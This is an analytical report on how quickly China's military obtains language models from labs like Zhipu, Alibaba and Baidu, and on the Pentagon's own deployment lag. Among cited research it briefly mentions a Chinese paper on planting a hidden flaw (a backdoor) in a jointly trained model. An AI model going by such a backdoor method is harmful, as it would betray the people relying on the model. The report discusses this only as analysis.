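| Main effect | Exporters need a licence to send the company American-controlled goods, such as advanced chips | The Pentagon may not sign contracts with the company and, from 2027, may not buy its products through third parties |
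| Labs added | Zhipu, in January 2025 | Alibaba and Baidu, in June 2026 |

The 1260H List is named after the section of the US defence act for 2021 that requires the Pentagon to name "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A company can qualify without doing any military business. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains that the law covers companies owned or controlled by the Chinese government or its military bodies, as well as "contributors" to military-civil fusion. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon describes the list as a way to counter fusion, which it says lets the PLA acquire technology from organisations that "appear to be civilian entities".

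Neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek appears in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026). Their absence is weak evidence about whether they have military ties, since the Pentagon can list only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States.

### Zhipu: the listing and the 2024 notice

The rule in the Federal Register (2025) names Zhipu and nine related companies in five Chinese cities and gives the same grounds for all ten. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), they advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research".

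That wording does not identify a PLA unit, a contract or a model. It could equally describe a joint paper with a military university or a product built for a command post. Zhipu said at the time that the decision had no factual basis. The Commerce Department may have better evidence, but its published grounds do not show that the PLA had any particular kind of access to Zhipu's models.

According to IANS, a procurement notice from October 2024, three months before the listing, called for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, where the buyer could adapt them for local use. The notice was only a request, but it came before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open-weight models famous.

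IANS does not specify which version the buyer wanted. At the time, Zhipu offered a small GLM model with open weights, which any contractor could have downloaded and installed, and kept its strongest models closed. Getting a closed model would have required a deal with Zhipu, which earns most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines. A completed purchase of a closed model would show that a frontier lab did custom work for a military customer, which is fuller access than a download gives, though still not early access.

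In a study for Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged it "very likely" that the PLA and the arms industry had built intelligence tools with models from Zhipu, Alibaba's cloud business, Meta and OpenAI, among others. Such use is no stronger evidence that Zhipu works for the PLA than that OpenAI does.

### Zhipu: the visits

The most serious allegation about any of the three companies is in an annex to the House committees' November 2026 report. According to IANS, the annex says that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence (intercepting communications), cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

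American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" when the information behind a judgement is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for a higher rating. The phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability such as 60%. The committees are not an intelligence agency, but they received classified briefings and probably use the phrase the same way.

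It also matters which claim the phrase applies to. To get from the visits to the conclusion that Zhipu gives the PLA special access, one has to accept four things:

1. People went to Zhipu's headquarters on several occasions.
2. Those people were associated with the 1st Bureau.
3. The visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company.
4. Zhipu used the channel to provide a model, or help with one.

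The committees assert the first two and have moderate confidence in the third. They do not say what the visitors discussed, so the fourth is a guess. "Associated with" is also vague and could describe a serving officer or a contractor.

The visits are compatible with several explanations. The visitors may have come to buy an installation of a published model, or to get one working. This seems the most likely explanation given Zhipu's business, and it would amount to custom work. They may have wanted to know what the next model could do. Zhipu's newest open-weight model is unusually good at cyber tasks, which would interest a unit that conducts cyber espionage. Or they may have come for an unreleased model, which would make the access lag negative and be the clearest case of fusion on record.

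The allegation is more worrying because the unit involved is a bureau that intercepts communications. Such a bureau probably counts as military intelligence, the only part of the PLA that arguably has a claim to a lab's unreleased weights in peacetime.

The report warrants some caution because the two Republican chairmen who released it, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, want Washington to extend federal restrictions from DeepSeek to other Chinese models. Military ties were also a secondary subject of the investigation, which, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), focused on where the models come from, how developers train them and how companies acquire them. The House Committee on Homeland Security also lists "frontier AI developers" among those the committees consulted, and some of these presumably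 compete with Zhipu.

The public account of the visits is short. The table of contents shows the annexes on Zhipu and state support both starting on page 47, so the Zhipu annex can be no longer than a page. A classified annex starts on page 49 and may contain more. IANS's account includes no reply from Zhipu about the visits.

In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that four of Zhipu's founders had previously worked on an AI research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. This account relies on Seyfferth's (2026) summary of the story for the German site Dr. Web. The report makes it more plausible that Zhipu's leaders know people in the security services, but it isn't evidence about who gets the company's models.

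### Alibaba: the memo

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against targets in the United States. According to the memo, Alibaba provided the Chinese government and the PLA with AI-related services and customer data, including internet addresses and payment records. The memo also alleged that employees had passed on knowledge of "zero-day" flaws, which are software weaknesses the maker doesn't yet know about. The newspaper could not verify the claims. Alibaba called them completely false and questioned the motives behind the leak.

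If the memo is right, Alibaba has done much more for the PLA than publish a model. But most of the alleged help is data and knowledge of software flaws. "AI-related services" might mean custom engineering, or just that a PLA unit rents servers from Alibaba's cloud business like any other customer. The newspaper's account doesn't mention an unreleased Qwen model. The allegation is therefore more relevant to espionage than to how soon the PLA gets Chinese models.

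### Alibaba: the Pentagon's list

Later that month Bloomberg reported that Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, had already told Congress on 7 October that Alibaba and Baidu should be added to the 1260H List. The Pentagon announced a new list on 13 February 2026 and then withdrew it. According to DLA Piper (2026), the June version is almost identical, and the only notable difference is that it keeps two memory-chip makers that the February version had left out.

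The Pentagon did not explain the withdrawal. It issued the final list weeks after President Trump met Xi in Beijing, according to Space War's *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military*. Diplomacy probably affected the timing, but the lists are nearly identical, which suggests that it had little effect on which companies the Pentagon chose.

In two sentences of published grounds, the Pentagon said that Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC, the commission that oversees central state enterprises, and that it contributes to China's defence industry because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The Pentagon gave the same grounds, word for word, for Baidu. It did not cite the memo's allegations, the PLA or any AI model in either entry.

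The same notice describes Tencent as indirectly affiliated with the PLA and the drone maker JOUAV as directly affiliated. Its entry for Alibaba does not mention the PLA, but that does not show that the Pentagon looked for a tie and failed to find one. The Pentagon needs only enough grounds to satisfy the law and has no duty to publish everything it knows. Its entry for the cybersecurity company Knownsec does not mention the PLA either, although WireScreen analysed more than 12,000 leaked Knownsec files, along with procurement records, and found that a subsidiary had won dozens of contracts with PLA cyber units.

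The evidence on Knownsec includes a named subsidiary, contracts and a military customer. Nobody has published comparable evidence on Alibaba.

Alibaba sued the Pentagon in a federal court in San Jose on 23 June. Dang (2026), in *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist*, reports that Alibaba accused the Pentagon of violating due process and the company's right to free speech. (Dang writes for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.) Alibaba says in the petition that it has an independent board, no relationship with SASAC and no military certification or licence. It also argues that every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with MIIT's rules, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*).

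Alibaba seems to be right that it is not affiliated with MIIT in the ordinary sense of the word. The Pentagon's best answer is that Congress made affiliation with the ministry a ground for listing, and that MIIT also supervises the agency that runs China's defence industry. But if regulation alone counts as affiliation, nearly any Chinese technology company could be listed, and a listing would be almost no evidence of military work.

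The point about licences is weaker than it sounds, because a company can work for the PLA without a weapons certificate.

The listing still stands. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) noted in June that the Pentagon had so far won such cases, because courts generally defer to federal agencies. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports two setbacks for the Pentagon in August. An appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support the claim that it contributed to China's defence industry, and told the lower court to reconsider. Another federal court temporarily blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec.

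Alibaba has won a narrower court victory. A separate rule barred the Pentagon from working with any company whose lobbyists also represented a company on the list of Chinese military companies. On 26 October a judge suspended this rule in Alibaba's case, after granting a first reprieve in July. Alibaba can hire Washington lobbyists again, but the court has not yet decided whether Alibaba is a Chinese military company.

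Alibaba told the Global Times that it is neither a military company nor "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026). It has also said that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology, not for defence or intelligence. Procurement notices suggest that the PLA wants to use Qwen, but Alibaba's account of its purpose could be true even if the PLA does so, because others can download Qwen for free and use it in ways Alibaba didn't intend.

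### Baidu: a test of a public chatbot

In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a laboratory at the PLA's Information Engineering University had tested its military AI system on Ernie, Baidu's language model. The month before, the laboratory's researchers had published a paper in a Chinese journal about connecting the system to Ernie and to a similar model from iFlytek. The system turned battlefield information into prompts, and the commercial models predicted what an opponent would do next.

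Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by about 11.5% on the first trading day after the weekend. The company replied that it had no partnership with the university and had provided no customised service, and that the researchers had used functions open to anyone online.

This explanation is credible because Baidu had opened its Ernie chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, so the researchers could have run such a test with an ordinary account. The paper came out three to four months later, so one PLA laboratory took at most that long to try a new public product. A laboratory experiment is much more limited than permitted use by a military unit.

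The case also shows that military researchers can use a closed model without the developer's help. They can't use it for secret work, however, because Baidu's computers process whatever they send. The laboratory also gets no weights to keep or adapt. If the newspaper report is fully accurate, the PLA had less access to Ernie than the hospital that installed DeepSeek's R1-70B had to that model.

The test does not explain why the Pentagon listed Baidu two years later. Baidu "categorically" rejected the listing and said there was no credible justification for it.

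### Commercial reasons to avoid military work

The drop in Baidu's share price shows roughly how much a reputation for military ties can cost a company. Baidu was worth a little under $40 billion at the time, so it lost more than $4 billion in market value, over seven times the published value of the PLA's AI contracts for 2023 and 2024. Investors may have overreacted, and share prices can recover. Even so, a company that lost a small fraction of that sum because of bad press would struggle to earn it back from the PLA's small AI contracts.

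Listed companies also face legal restrictions. An Entity listing makes American chips harder to get, which is a serious problem for a lab that trains large models. A 1260H listing has narrower direct effects, and Cleary Gottlieb expected the ban on Pentagon contracts to have little immediate impact on most listed companies. The risk of further measures is more serious. Holland & Knight (2026) warns that listed companies may face export controls on military users and are more likely to be added to a Treasury list that restricts American investors.

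Foreign partners also tend to leave early. MLex expected Zhipu's listing to damage business confidence and international cooperation, in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025). Alibaba says in its lawsuit that it is losing backers in the United States and describes the damage as a "shadow over every US relationship", according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026).

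Alibaba, which has a large foreign business, lost its lobbyists in Washington within weeks. *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that all of them dropped the company because of the new rule, but a source told Baptista and Chen that Alibaba had fired dozens of them.

These consequences deter a company only if it can avoid them by not working with the PLA. The Pentagon's published grounds for listing Alibaba and Baidu don't allow for that. A Chinese internet company cannot avoid being regulated by MIIT, so if that relationship is enough for a listing, refusing military contracts won't protect it. Once listed, it also has less to lose by accepting them.

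Zhipu's fundraising and stock-market success since January 2025 show that a blacklisted lab can do well. Zhipu still has reason to avoid further trouble because it wants foreign customers for its models, but Washington has already used one of its strongest measures against the company.

### Would they hold against a state request?

Whether a lab can refuse PLA work depends on who is asking. If an ordinary PLA unit publishes a tender, a lab can choose not to bid. An integrator will probably install the lab's open-weight model anyway, so the unit gets most of what it wanted without the lab working with it directly. Commercial caution is enough to keep a lab from bidding in such cases, which is consistent with how few frontier labs are among the known winners of PLA contracts.

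A request from China's top leaders would be different, because Alibaba would not risk a fight with them to keep a foreign customer. In late 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. Neither action involved the PLA, but they showed Alibaba's managers that the Chinese government could hurt the company at least as badly as the US government could.

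Companies seem to heed Beijing's wishes in smaller matters too. In July 2026 members of the USCC, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai but could not get meetings with some leading technology companies, even though the companies had a commercial reason to reassure them. In *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, Razdan (2026) reports that analysts attributed the refusals to Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. This is modest evidence, since skipping a meeting is a small concession and the companies may have had their own reasons to avoid awkward questions.

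If the request came from a minor military office, a lab's managers might be able to resist it by pointing out that complying could hurt sales abroad.

Commercial pressure would be least likely to stop a lab from helping the PLA's military intelligence services. A lab risks sanctions, lost customers and a falling share price only if outsiders find out, and China's intelligence law punishes people who reveal secret intelligence work. A lab that expected its help to stay hidden would have little commercial reason to refuse, apart from the risk of a leak. If the House committees are right about who visited Zhipu, the visitors came from military intelligence.

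## Universities and military institutes that build models for the PLA

The PLA can also get language models without dealing with a frontier lab. It runs its own universities and research institutes, and several other state universities have long worked for it. Their researchers can take a published model from any country, adapt it to a military task and hand the result to a unit.

### The institutes and their budgets

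The National University of Defence Technology and the Academy of Military Science belong to the PLA itself. Seven public universities outside the PLA work so closely with it that they are known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence". They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University. MIIT, the ministry that supervises the defence industry, also supervises all seven.

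In McFaul and colleagues' award data, each of the seven won AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, 114 in total. Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33, including one worth almost $700,000 to design and verify an unnamed algorithm. Harbin Engineering University won ten, including one for a model that reorganises the missions of underwater drone swarms. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific research organisation, won another 92, worth $19.8 million.

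Slightly more than half of the contracts won by research institutions went to institutions outside the Seven Sons and the Academy of Sciences. Many of these winners are civilian universities, which answer to the education ministry or a local government. Some had no well-documented ties to the defence sector, yet sold the PLA products with clear military uses.

These sums are too small to pay for training a frontier model, so the researchers have to start from somebody else's. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the 2.788 million hours of chip time used to train DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $5.6 million, eight times the value of Northwestern Polytechnical's algorithm contract.

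### Why the institutes build small models

A small model is cheap to adapt and can run on modest hardware. A model with 13 billion parameters needs 26 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs 6.5 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. The full DeepSeek R1 needs at least nine H100 chips, which together draw about six kilowatts, far more than a small drone can supply. A drone could send queries to a distant data centre instead, but an enemy could jam the radio link.

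*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that PLA experts prioritize "lightweight" models for this reason. It also describes LoRA, a technique that leaves a model's original numbers unchanged and trains small extra tables to adjust their effect. A typical table inside Meta's Llama-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or 26.2 million numbers. LoRA can adjust it with two 5,120-by-8 tables that hold 81,920 numbers in all, about 0.3% as many, so a university department can afford the training.

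A small model can come close to a frontier model on the narrow task it was trained for, but it has much less general knowledge and performs worse on problems unlike its training examples. A model that recognises ships cannot plan a resupply operation, and a small language model is more likely to make mistakes in a long chain of reasoning. These limits matter little for a camera on a drone, but a great deal for a planning staff or a cyber unit that must find an unknown flaw in unfamiliar software. The institutes can therefore meet some of the PLA's needs without the frontier labs, but probably not the most demanding ones.

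### ChatBIT

The best-known product of this research is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions and for intelligence from public sources. Six researchers described it in a June 2024 paper, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Some came from institutes of the Academy of Military Science and others from universities. (The "BIT" in the name probably stands for Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons.)

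The team started from Llama-13B, which Meta introduced in February 2023, and trained it further on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, Tom's Hardware reported. It then compared the resulting model, ChatBIT, with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot built on Llama. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT also described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly, while Vicuna got it wrong.

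This test was fairly easy for ChatBIT because BLEU and ROUGE reward military wording, which a model trained on military dialogues will naturally use. Vicuna had no such training. Tom's Hardware said in a headline that ChatBIT allegedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance, but Cheung attributes that figure to Vicuna, so Tom's Hardware probably confused the two models. According to OODA Loop, the ChatBIT researchers did not say whether anyone had put the model into service. They also thought current language models invented too many facts for direct use in intelligence work.

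Meta's licence forbids military use, but Meta has no practical way to enforce this against someone who already has the model. The company told Fortune (2024) that the role of a "single, and outdated" version of Llama was irrelevant. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but the model was 16 months old when the paper appeared.

Researchers at the state-owned aircraft and arms maker AVIC also experimented with Llama. They used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and reported that it raised their simulated scores by roughly 25–31%. Like ChatBIT, this was research and is not evidence that any unit had a working system. But it shows that Chinese military researchers could begin serious work on language models without help from a Chinese lab.

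### Patents and contractors' claims

Haver gathered broader evidence for Recorded Future's 2025 study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence. She read PLA newspapers, academic papers, patent filings, procurement records and contractors' websites, mostly from 2023 onwards, but did not test whether the technology worked. She describes five PLA patent applications for intelligence work and a sixth from a research academy of the arms group NORINCO.

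| Filed in 2024 | Applicant | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Academy of Military Science (war research) | Turn internet reports into data on events | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| September | Academy of Military Science (systems engineering) | Summarise public-source intelligence | Models from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Zhipu, Baidu and Alibaba |
| September | National University of Defence Technology | Extract events from text | Haver gives none |
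| October | National University of Defence Technology | Process satellite images | Meta's Llama |
| October | NORINCO's research academy | Support every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM, from Zhipu and Tsinghua University |
| December | Academy of Military Science (information research) | Write Chinese briefs from English websites | Llama and BLOOM, plus ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan |

Four of the six patent filings name American models and three name Chinese models. But naming a model in a patent is weak evidence that the inventors ran it. The systems-engineering application lists Gopher and Chinchilla, which Google DeepMind never released to the public. NORINCO's academy also filed a patent in April 2024 on using videos from OpenAI's Sora to influence enemy decisions, eight months before OpenAI opened Sora to customers. Some of these lists are probably just surveys of the field.

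In its intelligence patent, the most detailed, NORINCO proposes to train ChatGLM on reports from human agents, intercepted signals, maps and satellite images, technical data on weapons, and public sources. Military specialists would check the training examples, and ready-made prompts would guide analysts and commanders. Such material has to stay on a closed network, and ChatGLM, an open-weight model family, can run on one.

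Haver also found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records. She judged only three to be likely purchases or attempted purchases for intelligence work, and another fifteen to be plausible but unconfirmed. In one of the three, a shipbuilding research institute under American export restrictions asked for a tool with an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers from this that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but it may only have wanted compatible software, since many other developers' models accept requests in OpenAI's format.

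The contractor DataExa sells its military model, Tianji, in versions with 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion parameters, according to China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. The largest apparently needs six of Huawei's Ascend chips. DataExa says a joint command centre used Tianji to cut the whole sequence, from assessing a threat through assessing the damage of an attack, to eight seconds. No outside party has checked this claim.

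Judging by its sizes, Tianji, which DataExa calls "China's first military large model", is probably a set of public models with additional training for military use. Alibaba has published Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, and Zhipu and Tsinghua published one with 130 billion. DataExa has also said that it works with both model families.

The market also seems small. The integrator TRS reported 90 new defence customers for its public-source intelligence business in 2024, but the whole business earned only 25 million yuan, about $3.4 million.

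### Training on American answers

Meta's weights were free to download, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. Chinese military researchers have partly got around this through distillation. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, and AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carried its findings. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters checked them and added about two dozen military-linked cases.

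The usual procedure is simple:

1. The researchers write a large set of questions or tasks.
2. They send these to the American "teacher" model and save its answers.
3. They throw out or correct the bad answers.
4. They train a smaller "student" model on what remains.
5. They install the student on their own network, where it no longer needs the teacher.

Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, quotes their finding of "no significant differences" between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. AsiaOne describes the code as sensitive, but the training examples were presumably less sensitive than the code the Chinese model would handle later, since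 sending secret code to an American company would defeat the purpose.

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. They collected eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

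The total of more than 80 includes work other than military models trained on the outputs of American models. One paper in the review, from the National University of Defence Technology, describes shrinking an image-processing model to fit on drones, which is ordinary engineering that doesn't require an American teacher model. Cheung finds that most distillation for public security uses Chinese teacher models. He also cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an example of hiding a model's origin, but its title describes a way to plant a hidden flaw in a model that several parties train together. Neither Cheung nor AsiaOne gives the number of papers that used OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

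Cheung argues that the most valuable capability to obtain is frontier reasoning, the step-by-step working that is expensive to develop. The military examples don't yet support this, because GPT-3.5, InstructGPT and Claude 3 Haiku were not frontier reasoning models. He points out that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so these papers describe work with the models of 2023 and 2024. Later military work may well be more ambitious.

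Civilian researchers had moved on to reasoning models by late 2024. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. This case comes from a second Reuters review, which covered more than 300 documents and was reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). According to the same article, distillation can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too heavily are left waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

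### Joint research with the labs

The institutes could get more than public models if frontier labs worked with them directly. Chinese AI companies already work with universities. Zhipu and Tsinghua developed ChatGLM together, and researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan published a paper in February 2026 on training a small model to coordinate AI agents.

Links between a frontier lab and a PLA institute are harder to document. Haver and Cheung describe papers and patents by military institutes, universities and state arms groups, but none that a frontier lab wrote with a PLA institute. They weren't counting such papers, so it is unclear how common they are. SCSP, a Washington think tank, says in its interactive report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that DeepSeek and Qwen have "documented state use and research" and that MiniMax and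 Moonshot have indirect ties. However, researchers can use a lab's model without any contact with the lab.

The evidence on shared laboratories and staff is no better. The closest is Bloomberg's report on the earlier careers of four Zhipu founders, which does not cover whether engineers now move between Zhipu and the PLA.

Even a jointly written paper would show only that the named people cooperated on one piece of work, not that the lab had given the institute its weights. British organisations have published more than 1,500 papers a year with PLA-affiliated institutes since 2020, according to *From Innovation to Weaponisation* (2025) by Strider, an intelligence company. Strider includes the Seven Sons and state arms groups among these institutes and counts papers from all of science and engineering. MERICS (2023), a German research institute on China, lists a paper by researchers at ETH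 Zurich and Wuhan University on tracking underwater drones among its examples of AI research with Chinese defence institutes. Britain and Switzerland have no policy of military-civil fusion, so something other than state direction must explain much of this cooperation.

A paper's dates could reveal much more about the PLA's access to a model than its author list. If a lab and a PLA university submitted test results for a model before its public release, the university would have had access before the public did (a negative access lag), even if it had only sent questions to the lab's servers.

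### Does reliance on foreign models count against fusion?

PLA researchers spent 2023 and 2024 adapting Llama and collecting answers from GPT-3.5, which seems odd if the PLA could have any Chinese lab's best model on request. They may have had no special access to Chinese models, or they may have had or been able to get such access but used the American models because they were better.

Alibaba's behaviour supports the second explanation. In an April 2025 paper, its researchers described using the American models GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models, even though Alibaba had full access to every Qwen model, released or not. A PLA institute with that access might have done the same.

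The timing is also roughly what one would expect if the PLA had been using American models because they were better. SCSP plots the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. China trailed by about 26 points in September 2023 and by about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. PLA buyers started asking for DeepSeek within weeks.

Quality doesn't fully explain the ChatBIT team's choice of Llama. In September 2023, nine months before the ChatBIT paper appeared, Alibaba published a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was stronger than Llama-13B on standard tests. The team may have started before that release, or may have preferred a model that other researchers already knew well. Either way, it passed over a free Chinese model, so its choice of Llama is weak evidence of which Chinese models it could get.

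The use of an American model is weak evidence that researchers lacked privileged access to Chinese ones. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers with such access would still have used an American model 80% of the time in those years, and researchers without it 90% of the time. Someone who initially put the probability of privileged access at 50% would lower it only to 47% after seeing one American model in use. Several papers would add little more evidence if they all reflected the same gap in quality between American and Chinese models.

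Secrecy weakens the inference further. Researchers with an unreleased Chinese model would be unlikely to describe it in a public journal, so the published papers would over-represent public and foreign models even if privileged access were common.

The use of foreign models is therefore only slight evidence against privileged access. It is better evidence against the stronger claim that Chinese labs were already meeting all the PLA's needs, since the researchers at Unit 96941 put effort into building a tool that a good domestic supplier might have sold them.

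Papers about work done in 2026 should be more informative, at least on cyber operations. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. American models now have less of an advantage in that field, so if PLA cyber researchers keep using them, quality will be a weaker explanation. Given the usual delays, most of those papers will not appear before 2027 or 2028.

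## How quickly US forces get new American models

The best American models are mostly closed, so US forces can rarely download them the way a PLA unit can download DeepSeek's. In 2026 the Pentagon set itself a 30-day limit for getting new models to its staff. Two models with known release dates took about two months and six months to reach its main AI platform, which handles only unclassified work.

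### The 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted the 30-day limit in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, which would be "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

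The rule covers only purchasing and gives the Pentagon no power over labs. A lab that can't deliver updates quickly may lose a contract to one that can, but it isn't breaking the law. The rule also applies only to future purchases, and the Pentagon had already reached agreements with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in 2025. The memo also doesn't define "deployed", so a trial version for a few users might count.

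A 30-day lag makes sense given how often labs release models. If a lab releases a new model every 120 days, US forces with a 30-day lag have its latest model three-quarters of the time. With a 90-day lag they have it a quarter of the time, and with a lag of 120 days or more they never have it.

Hegseth's memo also names the "blockers" he wanted removed:

- limits on sharing data inside the department
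- authorisations to operate, the formal security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network
- testing and certification
- contracting
- hiring

A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also wanted offices to accept each other's security approvals quickly instead of repeating the work. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The memo also calls for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of a model, a central demand in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

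### Release dates and arrival dates

GenAI.mil is a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial AI models. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it launched on 9 December 2025, offering only Google's Gemini. The site operates at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for computing services that may handle sensitive but unclassified information.

| Model | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Lag | Against the 30-day rule |
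|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 27 April 2026 | About 8 weeks, by Google's count | Nearly twice the limit |
| GPT-5.4, in ChatGPT Mil | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 179 days | About six times the limit |
| Grok for Government | Version not named | 31 August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said GenAI.mil users were getting the Gemini model "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The gap was probably slightly longer. The Pentagon announced the addition on 27 April (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*), 58 to 85 days after the model's release, depending on which day in February it came out.

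However, GenAI.mil users had already used Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview mode for several weeks. The access lag ends at the first permitted use, so it may have been much shorter than eight weeks. If the preview lasted four weeks, the first users had the model about four weeks after its commercial release, just inside the limit. Nextgov/FCW doesn't say when the preview began or how many people were in it.

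ChatGPT Mil, the military version of OpenAI's chatbot, missed the limit by a wide margin. It opened on 31 August with a model that a person familiar with the work called "5.4 Terra", according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. This was probably plain GPT-5.4, because OpenAI did not use names such as Terra until GPT-5.6. GPT-5.4 had gone on sale almost six months earlier, on 5 March (Fortune, 2026).

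By the end of August, GPT-5.4 was no longer close to OpenAI's best model. OpenAI had since released GPT-5.5 and, on 26 June, begun a limited preview of GPT-5.6, which comes in three sizes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls Sol the flagship and Terra the balanced model for everyday work. The Pentagon's users were to get GPT-5.6 Terra "soon". Even that upgrade would leave them slightly behind Sol, which Techzine scores at 59 on a general intelligence index, against 55 for Terra.

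Other officials could get GPT-5.6 sooner. By 4 August OpenAI was offering it for government work through a version of ChatGPT that had passed the standard federal review of cloud services, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). A civilian agency could therefore have had a newer model than the one soldiers got on GenAI.mil four weeks later.

Grok arrived on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, some eight months after the Department of War announced its agreement with xAI in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. The target had been early 2026, according to eWeek's *US Department of War Expands GenAI.mil Platform With xAI*. The department's launch announcement did not identify the version of Grok, so the model's age at launch cannot be measured.

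### Why ChatGPT took so long

OpenAI announced on 9 February that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). ChatGPT launched there 203 days later. In June, an OpenAI official still expected the launch in "early July", according to Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The delay came after Hegseth's memo, so his campaign against blockers did not remove enough of them for a quick launch.

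A former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". It goes roughly like this:

1. The department finds the computing power and builds an environment separate from the commercial ChatGPT, because sensitive data cannot go through the public service.
2. It works out who the users are, what each may see, which data the model will draw on and what people are likely to ask.
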